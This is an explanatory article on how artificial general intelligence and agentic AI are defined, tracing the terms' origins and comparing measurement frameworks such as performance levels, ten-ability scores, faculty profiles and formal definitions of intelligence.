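# Definitions of artificial general intelligence and their relation to agentic AI

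## What do "artificial general intelligence" and "agentic AI" mean, and where do the terms come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the breadth and level of a human mind, able to do the intellectual tasks that people do and to learn new ones. *AGI*, an overview from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, says the term commonly refers to a hypothetical system that would match or exceed human ability across the vast majority of cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. For example, a single program might keep a company's accounts, draft its leases and, when the company buys a vineyard, learn about grapes and plan the harvest.

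Agentic AI means AI that pursues a goal over many steps with limited supervision. A system that works this way is called an AI agent. Coding assistants are a familiar example. When a programmer reports that a website's checkout page crashes, the assistant opens the relevant files, guesses at a cause, changes a line, and runs the site's tests. If the tests fail, it tries something else. The programmer comes back later to a proposed repair. The term "agentic AI" is used loosely, and *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025) notes that some technical blogs reserve it for a framework in which several agents operate together.

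Most of the systems that people now call agentic run on a language model, a program that its developers train to predict the next word in a passage of text. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that good prediction requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, so the model learns these as well. By itself, a language model only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are functions that other software can run for it, such as a web search or a calculator. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a tool call as a response that triggers a tool to run. In practice, the model writes the function's name and input values, and ordinary software runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

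That ordinary software is the harness. It gives the model tools, memory and the means to act, and it makes judgments about "the AI" ambiguous. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), points out that the intelligence credited to a model depends on the harness around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The paper still recommends testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose how the parts fit together and a score for the model alone would be a poor guide to how the system performs in use.

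### Narrow AI and general AI

The "general" in AGI distinguishes it from narrow AI, meaning programs that do well at one task or a small family of tasks. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel's opening chapter in the 2007 book that spread the term, lists typical tasks of the time: chess, medical diagnosis, driving, algebra and theorem-proving. Some narrow programs are extremely good at their task but can't do unrelated ones. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* cites Deep Blue, the company's chess computer, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence better than any human scientist.

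The contrast began as a complaint about where research effort was going. Pennachin and Goertzel thought that solving small, well-defined problems one at a time would contribute much less to building a thinking machine than many researchers assumed. They argued that the best way to build one aspect of a mind in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it inside an integrated system, so a superb chess program may contain little that anyone can reuse.

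Humans are the usual standard for general intelligence, but Pennachin and Goertzel acknowledged that human intelligence is itself rather specialised. Most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. They handle faces, speech and movement easily, but need slow, cumbersome aids such as mathematics for many other problems. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and a definition of AGI has to include a threshold, whether stated or implied.

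### How AGI got its name

The earliest use of "artificial general intelligence" cited in this literature is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), written for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories would set off an arms race too fast to control, and that advanced AI could have much the same effect. He argued that people had limited how fast weapons could be developed and built during the Cold War, because they tire, make mistakes, go home at night and sometimes resist. Computers had already taken over many lines of work, but there was not yet "a general replacement for the human brain".

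His definition of advanced artificial general intelligence follows from that worry. It covers systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Gubrud's examples include organising a mine, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. The systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, and they need only the competence their application requires. He also expected that users could copy them without educating each copy for twenty years, and network "armies of them" to work on large problems. The founding text therefore mentions collaboration between AI systems, but as a possible use of AGI rather than part of its definition.

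Burnell and colleagues quote this definition without the words "industrial or military", which makes it sound more like a remark about minds in general, but Gubrud was describing a replacement for workers and soldiers.

The popular use of the term has a separate origin. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, a 2011 blog post, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel recalls that he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he told MIRI in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Neither Goertzel nor Legg knew of Gubrud's paper.

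The date the term was coined is slightly uncertain. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, say 2001, while Goertzel remembers "2002 or so". In an abstract dated 22 August, Voss (2002), another contributor, gives the forthcoming book's title as *Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, so the term was in use by then and the old title had not been fully dropped. Marcus, in *Is AGI the right goal for AI?*, also counts Voss as a coiner, whereas Goertzel credits only Legg.

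Goertzel rejected the existing term "strong AI" partly because its opposite is "weak AI", an odd label for a champion chess computer, and partly because philosophers already used it for John Searle's idea about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He also had reservations about "artificial general intelligence". He conceded that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is.

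The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) loosely defines AGI as systems with "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control" that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts. They must also be able to learn to solve problems that were unknown to them when they were built. Later writers often repeat this definition, which included both learning and autonomy from the start of AGI as a named field.

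The editors, Pennachin and Goertzel, also use both as tests in their opening chapter, where they explain why famous older projects fall short. The General Problem Solver, an early program that broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals, could solve puzzles like the Towers of Hanoi, but "there is no learning involved". SOAR, a long-running attempt at a unified theory of thought, fails the other test because its builders had not given it real autonomy or self-understanding, which left it "a disembodied problem-solving tool". A system could be fairly versatile and still fall short because it only solved problems people gave it.

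However, autonomy here meant something slightly different from what it means in discussions of agents today, and the first people to use the term AGI disagreed about how independent an AGI would be. The chapter describes a program that controls itself "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings", which is closer to having a personality than to completing a task unsupervised. Voss applies the word mainly to learning, saying that his system acquires knowledge autonomously and improves its own abilities through self-directed study. Gubrud's concept involved hardly any independence of will. He was alarmed by a war machine that could run itself and yet be "ordered into action without delay or resistance".

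### Agents, and how "agentic" spread

The word "agent" has a separate and longer history in computing. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces it to a 1973 paper by Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger on the actor model, a way of organising computation. They called an actor an "active agent" that performs its scripted part on cue. By the mid-1980s researchers were writing about several agents sharing one environment, and use of the word grew rapidly in the 1990s.

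People still cite Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings's 1995 account more than any other from that decade. Botti explains the four properties of what they called the weak notion of agency. Autonomy means operating without direct human intervention. Social ability means being able to deal with other agents or with people, by cooperating or competing. Reactivity means noticing changes in the surroundings and responding in time, and proactiveness means taking the initiative towards a goal instead of only responding. A program that rebooks stranded air passengers would have all four properties if it ran overnight unattended, caught a cancellation within minutes, bargained for seats with another airline's program, and started looking for alternatives as soon as a storm appeared in the forecast.

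Wooldridge and Jennings also described a stronger notion, which adds human-like attributes such as belief, intention and obligation. Philosophers have long argued about whether those words apply to any machine. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* (2023), an early survey of the current kind of agent, avoids the argument and treats an agent as an artificial entity that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts. The weak notion's four properties, whether read strictly or loosely, include neither human-level ability nor breadth, so a program that does only one job can satisfy all of them.

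Research on agents grew into a field with its own standards and conferences. According to Botti, a standards body began issuing protocols for communication between agents in 1996, and several conferences merged into one on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems in 2002. The merger happened around the time Legg answered Goertzel's email. Researchers never agreed on what "agent" means. Wooldridge and Jennings had warned that the word might become "a noise term", open to abuse and misuse, and Bent thinks this has largely happened.

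"Agentic" came from psychology. Albert Bandura popularised it in a 1986 book about people's capacity to act intentionally and exercise control over their circumstances, and for years it described humans. It moved into AI after engineers changed how they build agents. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) contrasts older designs, which depended on hand-written rules or on training against a narrowly defined reward, with agents that use a language model as a general-purpose controller. The newer agents can often cope with environments they were not specifically prepared for. The histories of the two terms meet in these agents, because the language model brings some breadth and the harness turns its text into action.

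Wooldridge and Jennings had already treated being an agent as a matter of degree by distinguishing weak and stronger notions of it. Bent calls this degree agenticness. From 2023 researchers broke it down into several dimensions, such as the complexity of the goal and how independently the system works. One influential version, from Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI that year, measures how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with little direct supervision. "Agentic AI" had entered mainstream industrial vocabulary by October 2025, according to *Validity Is What You Need* (2025). Botti argues that the term is often a buzzword for what the field had long called intelligent agents, and that the people using it risk reinventing decades of work on coordination and negotiation. He is right about the vocabulary, since the 1995 properties cover most of what the new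 term describes, but the range of work a single agent can attempt has changed much more than the idea of an agent.

### Breadth, level and independence

Much confusion about AGI comes from conflating generality, or how many things a system can do, with performance, or how well it does them. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first large language models would attempt almost anything a person could put into words, but they performed poorly and were, in Musser's phrase, "barely articulate".

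People disagree about whether breadth or human-level performance matters more. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language", which makes sense only if breadth is what counts. The definition in METR's overview requires both, so a general but weak system does not qualify under it. Testing for human-level performance is a separate problem.

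Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, which places it further along the same two scales. A calculator is superhuman only at arithmetic, so it is not superintelligent. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point" and always expected machines to pass it.

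Neither scale measures how far a system acts without human direction. Botti's simplest agent is a thermostat, which can switch the heating on and off all winter without supervision but does nothing else. A language model that answers one question and then waits for the next can handle a much wider range of tasks, but it does far less on its own. Yet the 2007 book included autonomous self-control in the meaning of AGI, and some current writers present agentic AI as the stage after AGI. Writers disagree about whether acting and collaborating are part of AGI, a step beyond it, or a separate property.

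## What does "human-level" mean, and how is it measured?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, but "people" could mean average adults, trained professionals or the best performers alive. A chess program that beats 90% of all adults may still lose to most members of a chess club. Legg's early description of AGI was a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), including Legg, observed in *Position* that this description does not specify which tasks or which people.

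### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a grid of performance and generality. Performance has six levels. Generality is either narrow or general, where "general" means covering a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. They grade autonomy separately.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
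|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | online services that pass small tasks to human workers |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | none |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, Dall-E 2 | none |
| 4: Virtuoso | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
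| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none (this would be superintelligence) |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. For English composition, the comparison group is people who are literate and fluent in English, and for tax law it would presumably be people who know tax law. The group changes with the task, and nobody belongs to all of the groups, because a typical translator is not also a typical accountant and a typical chemist. A system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks would be rated only "Competent", even though no individual human has that range of skills.

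Morris and colleagues declined to specify what share of tasks counts as "most". They expected it to be very high but below 100%, since people count as generally intelligent despite failing at many tasks. They also described a test, but did not supply one, that would grow as testers added tasks. They noted that it is easier to show that a system falls short than that it qualifies, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

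A rating can also depend on who is using the system. Morris and colleagues rated Dall-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because it drew better than most people, although it sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers. They thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most users did not know how to write prompts that got its best work.

The grid is most useful for sorting out disagreements. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig's claim that the language models of 2023 were already AGI corresponds to the Emerging level. Legg's description fits Competent. OpenAI's definition requires systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match with Virtuoso. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree about what the systems can do, and differ only over whether the standard for AGI is an unskilled person or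 the top 1% of skilled people.

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots Emerging overall but Competent at short essays and simple programming. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) also gave an Emerging rating to systems from around 2024, so neither rating covers the models of 2026.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also objected to treating generality as either-or and, as Lassiter and Bent recount, proposed five degrees based on the breadth of tasks a system has mastered. This seems an improvement, because a system that handled all ordinary office work but no music or mathematics would fit neither of the original columns. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, gives the grid only partial credit on two further points: how percentiles translate into levels needs more specification,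 and there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the tests. Google DeepMind also remains involved in choosing the tests, although it has its own systems to grade.

### Ten abilities and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) provides a list of things to test, which the grid lacked. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", and it scores AI systems from 0% to 100%.

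The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an account of human intelligence based on a century of factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of test scores that rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top of a hierarchy, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow this scheme.

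Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence into ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, and split each ability's points among narrower skills. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction (working out a rule from examples), two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what someone else knows or believes), one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. Many of the questions are easy for people. One asks whether a shopper who picks up a can of crisps is likely to know that the crisps inside are mouldy. Another asks for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened, to test whether the model will invent an answer.

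| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | from recognising letters to composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | from arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
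| Long-term memory storage | keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's scores add up to 57 (9 + 10 + 10 + 7 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 4 + 6 + 3). Knowledge, literacy and mathematics contribute 29 points, just over half the total, and the model lost only one point across the three. Of the 43 points it missed overall, it lost 22 on the three memory abilities and seven on speed, which includes tests such as reacting to a cue or drawing circles quickly with a mouse. Someone who thinks this kind of speed doesn't matter for AGI would consider the total slightly unfair. Hendrycks and colleagues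 accept that other weightings could be reasonable, and say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth.

The scores date from October 2025 and are for GPT-5 in its automatic mode. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the models of 2026 have no official score. Later models have overtaken GPT-5 in part of the reasoning category. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, much as in the induction questions. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) reports that versions of GPT-5 scored roughly 10% to 18% on it. GPT-5.5 had reached 85% by April 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

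GPT-5 already had two of the four induction points, so even full marks after that huge improvement would raise its total only from 57% to 59%. It already had all ten points in mathematics, so later models can't score higher there, however advanced their work. A test built around an educated adult can't measure progress beyond that standard. Any large rise in the total since 2025 would have to come from memory, vision, hearing or speed.

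Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100% represents someone highly proficient in every area tested, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Few graduates could give the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, describe the role of Iran's Guardian Council and also solve a calculus problem. GPT-5's score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that it had 57% of an educated person's abilities. Burnell and colleagues criticize existing tests, including this one, for lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Without such a comparison, nobody knows what a typical educated adult would score.

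### What an average hides

Adding up the ten scores assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth scores 90%, and so does a system that gets 9 out of 10 on everything, although the two would be very different to work with. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for long-term memory storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the ten separate scores alongside the total.

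One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. The evenly good system still gets 90%, but the lopsided one and GPT-5 both get 0 because each has at least one score of zero.

Fourati argues for an average that penalises low scores more heavily. In people, an extreme weakness in one faculty usually impairs the others, since reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting recall. Engineered systems are similarly limited by their weakest part. Fourati therefore raises each score to an adjustable power *p*, averages the results, and takes the *p*-th root. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls towards 0, it approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even further. Fourati's final index averages the results for all values of *p* between −1 and 1.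 Using an earlier version of the scores, in which GPT-5 had 58%, the index is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

When a score is zero, the geometric mean depends heavily on the number used in its place. Fourati reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. Strictly, it should be 0, but the calculation replaces the zero with a millionth of full marks. Using a hundredth instead would give about 39%. The imaginary system with nine perfect scores gets 0 with a true zero, 25% with a millionth and 63% with a hundredth. A zero means only that the system earned no points on a particular set of questions, and no test can distinguish a system with no memory at all from one with a millionth of a normal memory.

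Fourati supports the index by noting that GPT-5's index score of 24% is much closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its ordinary average is. This is weak evidence, because the two scores can be far apart. The system with nine perfect scores and one zero would get only about 38% on the index even if it solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

Each way of averaging scores relies on an assumption about how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. A model that recalls facts unreliably can often look them up with a search tool, so a zero for recall need not make it fail at every task. A model that can't interpret images has no such easy fix if its job is reading X-rays. Because the importance of a weakness depends on the job, it makes sense to stop combining the scores into a single number.

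### Profiles in place of a total

Burnell and colleagues did this in March 2026. Their framework also has ten categories, which they call faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these at once.

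The list overlaps with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, but language models would look less capable when measured against it. General knowledge, literacy and mathematics make up three of the ten abilities in Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 scheme, and GPT-5 excelled at them. Burnell and colleagues treat reading comprehension as one part of perception, and scientific and mathematical knowledge as one part of memory. They also leave speed out of their ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, and recommend measuring it separately. Both groups drew on human psychology, and the differences between their lists show that it leaves considerable room for choice about which abilities to include and how to group them.

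To build a profile, evaluators would give a system a wide range of tasks for each faculty. They would keep the tasks private, because repeating answers from training data is little evidence of ability. An independent party would audit the tasks and results. The tasks should vary in format, since layout can affect scores, and some should be easy for people, because AI systems sometimes fail at those.

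The evaluators would then give the same tasks to a large group of people, with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. For each faculty, the system's result is the percentage of these people it outperforms. The result includes an estimate of uncertainty, because a model can give quite different answers when asked the same thing twice.

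This bar is lower than the earlier ones. Most adults with a high-school education have forgotten most of their chemistry, so a program could outperform 95% of them on a chemistry test and still fall below the median of the skilled adults Morris and colleagues had in mind. Both results would be correct, and a headline writer could describe either as human-level.

Burnell and colleagues rule out AGI for any system that lags behind people in one or more of the ten faculties, however well it does elsewhere, because it cannot match the generality of human intelligence. They write that a system above the median in all ten would match the cognitive capabilities of at least half of the sample, but they do not name a percentile at which AGI begins.

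A system that scored at the human median on all ten faculties would look average, but it would be more consistently capable than most people. It would beat half of people on each faculty, yet few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, the share would be one half multiplied by itself ten times, or about one person in a thousand. Human abilities tend to go together, so the real share must be larger, though still well under half.

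So far the framework is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are for hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues say that the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition have large gaps. They also acknowledge that researchers don't yet know how well a low score on a faculty predicts trouble with real tasks. Until someone carries out the plan, the October 2025 scores remain the most detailed attempt to measure a named model against this kind of definition, although no sample of people was tested for comparison.

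### Which humans, and which tasks?

Some critics think better measurement cannot fix the problems with the human standard. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, calls "human-level intelligence" a "sociological comparison" and argues that it fails as a definition because "human" is not a fixed reference point. People differ in culture, schooling and access to tools. Nobody has agreed on a standard set of tasks, on how to combine the results, or on how much time and computing power the human and the machine may each use.

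Majumdar instead defines generality as a system's expected performance on tasks drawn at random from a stated mix, within a stated budget of time, memory, computing power and other resources. For example, a system that succeeds at 95% of writing tasks and 40% of diagram-reading tasks would succeed 89.5% of the time on a mix of 90% writing and 10% diagrams, but 45.5% of the time if those proportions were reversed. It therefore makes no sense to ask how general a system is without specifying the mix of tasks.

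Majumdar also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix can make a system lose its AGI status. But a small change moves an average score only slightly, so the system's status changes only if its score was already close to the threshold. The result is a good reason to distrust announcements that a system has just crossed a threshold, but not to ignore the scores.

The best reply to Majumdar is that researchers can choose a comparison group and say what it is. Burnell and colleagues specify the population, the instructions and the access to tools. Once someone has written the tasks, the claim that a system outperforms 70% of a sample of that population on them will be definite. Majumdar's argument allows such a comparison as long as these details are given. It is still a strong objection to using "human-level" without them, and to Morris and colleagues' grid until someone specifies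 the tasks. Choosing the tasks will always involve judgment about which abilities matter.

### Are humans general?

Pennachin and Goertzel conceded in 2007 that human intelligence is rather specialised. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, go further and deny that it is general in any meaningful way. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is widely regarded as the best chess player in history but plays far worse than ordinary chess software. They argue that he is bad at chess by any standard except the human one. Evolution shaped humans for survival in the physical world, and people overlook the many things they can't do at all, such as finding their way by echoes as bats do. It is circular to define generality by reference to humans and then hold humans up as the model of it.

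Yann LeCun, one of the paper's four authors, had already made this argument in public, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that it confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do well in every possible environment. They consider the human brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

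Human intelligence probably isn't universal, but a definition of AGI only needs the range of human abilities to be worth matching. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an educated adult, and the comparison would work equally well if they had called the result "human-range AI". Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this argument and insist that the word "general" matters, because researchers who mistake human abilities for all abilities will set themselves too narrow a goal. They would rather judge systems by how quickly they learn useful new tasks, including tasks that no human can do.

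Their criticism is stronger against tests that stop at the human level. GPT-5's full marks in mathematics are one example, and Burnell and colleagues mention abilities with no human counterpart, such as perceiving the surroundings by laser. A human standard can show that a system has reached a certain level, but it provides little information about how far the system exceeds that level or about skills the standard doesn't include.

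### Do abilities still rise together?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense than AI researchers do. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers can measure this tendency with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for the most variation between people. This combination, called the first component, typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation.

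*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applied the method to AI by treating models as the test-takers. The data cover 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but more than half of the possible scores are missing. Nineteen models had results on all five of the main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. For these models, the first component accounted for 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in humans.

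Much of the agreement could arise simply because newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the figure fell to 77%. The component also explained most of the variation among models of similar age, accounting for 92% among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 77% among seven from the following six months. Krakauer attributes the lower figure for the later group to a change in how developers worked. They had all been building bigger models with more data, and then began to specialise.

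The fall is less dramatic than the title suggests. At 77%, the common component is still strong and statistically significant. Among four later models, it fell to 64% on a smaller set of benchmarks. There were also signs of a second component that separates long chains of reasoning from broad recall, but four models are too few for a proper test. The analysis confirmed only one component in each group large enough to test.

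Krakauer also reports that most of the remaining correlations are negative once the common component is removed, and takes this as evidence that models gain one skill at the expense of another. Some of this pattern is an artefact of removing the common component. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to that component, as they do here, the remainders of each model's scores must add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one benchmark has to be offset by low ones on others. This makes the average correlation between remainders about −0.25 whatever the models are like, and Krakauer's figure is −0.24. The overall negative tendency is therefore not evidence of a trade-off between skills, although the grouping of arithmetic with programming, and of competition mathematics with advanced science, may still be informative.

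If AI abilities do not cluster as human ones do, a theory built from human test scores may divide them in the wrong places. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition may turn out to be irrelevant to machines. However, neither they nor Hendrycks and colleagues need abilities to share a common factor, because both groups test each ability separately. Their lists are meant to cover what people can do, so a system that can't plan lacks a human ability, whether or not planning correlates with arithmetic in machines.

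When the common factor is weaker, one result is less useful for predicting another. General intelligence predicts people's job performance fairly well across many occupations, so an employer who sees a good score on one reasoning test can reasonably expect competence elsewhere. The same inference about an AI model is riskier, and the risk grows as developers specialise.

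## Must an AGI learn from experience?

When a good score on one task is a poor guide to the next, knowing how quickly a system can learn becomes more useful. Goldfeder and colleagues sort definitions of AGI partly by whether they describe AI that can do tasks out of the box or AI that can learn to do them. A program that knew the tax law of forty countries but couldn't learn another country's would do well on a test of existing skill, while one that knew no tax law but could master any country's in a week would fail at first. Many people would still consider the second program more intelligent.

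In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg, who had proposed the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter raised the same problem about people, asking whether a young child, who adapts quickly but knows little, is as intelligent as an adult. They answered that solving a hard problem immediately depends on experience, while solving it eventually may only require trying a vast number of possibilities. For them, intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as fast as the problem allows.

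### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter compared psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and reduced them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To express this mathematically, they treat the agent and its environment as taking turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The agent isn't told the rules, so it has to learn from the rewards which actions work best. In one example, a player repeatedly guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show. Guessing one head is best if the coins are fair, but a player who keeps count may notice that they are biased and change the guess.

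An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in every possible environment, added up so that simple environments count most:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
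- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights are necessary because there are infinitely many environments, which can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple ones by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. In an intelligence test, the expected answer for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

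Suppose that only three environments existed, with the invented values below. (Realistic complexities would be much larger.)

| Environment | K, in bits | Weight | Chess program's expected reward | Simple learner's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two buttons always pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A button pays only if it differs from the last one pressed | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1024 | 1 | 0 |

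The chess program's total is 1/1024, or about 0.001. The simple learner's is 0.8/8 + 0.4/32, or 0.1125, which is more than a hundred times higher even though it can't play chess. Legg and Hutter likewise rank a very basic agent, which only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, above Deep Blue.

Nobody can calculate the real total, because no program can compute K in general. A short program that prints a trillion zeros easily shows that the string has low complexity. Proving that no shorter program prints the same string means checking every shorter program, and some of them may run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Legg and Hutter accept this limitation and regard the formula as an ideal that practical tests can approximate.

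The weights are also disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. The weights also depend on the programming language, because it affects K, the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching languages changes K by at most a fixed amount, which is small for any reasonable choice. But K is an exponent, so a difference of ten bits changes an environment's weight about a thousandfold and could reverse the ranking of two agents.

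Universal intelligence also has no threshold for AGI. Legg and Hutter weren't sure that people would score highly, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from the human senses.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that general intelligence can be measured only against a stated range of tasks, not on one absolute scale for all minds. He thinks the tasks relevant to humans are the only range researchers can meaningfully assess for now. He also distrusts skill as a measure, because developers can give a system enough built-in knowledge or practice to excel at a task while it still has almost no ability to handle anything new.

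Chollet therefore defines intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, which is how well a system turns its starting knowledge and its experience into new skills. Skill itself is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". The core of his formula is a fraction:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the final test requires behaviour very different from what worked during practice. Priors are the share of the solution already in the system at the start. Experience is the relevant new information the system receives while practising.

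Suppose two systems both start with priors of 0.2 and reach the required skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.8. If the first needs 0.2 of experience and the second needs 0.6, the first scores 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2), or 2, and the second scores 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.6), or 1. The first system is therefore twice as intelligent by this measure, although both are equally skilled at the task. The full formula also accounts for how valuable each task is and how likely each course of practice is, and averages over all the tasks in the range.

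Chollet defines these quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. His practical substitute was the first set of ARC-AGI puzzles. The only prior knowledge needed to solve them is what people seem to be born with, such as an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and simple shapes.

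Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only true one, and others have questioned how much it covers. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that skill-acquisition efficiency captures everything people mean by "intelligence", though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the more practical concern that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

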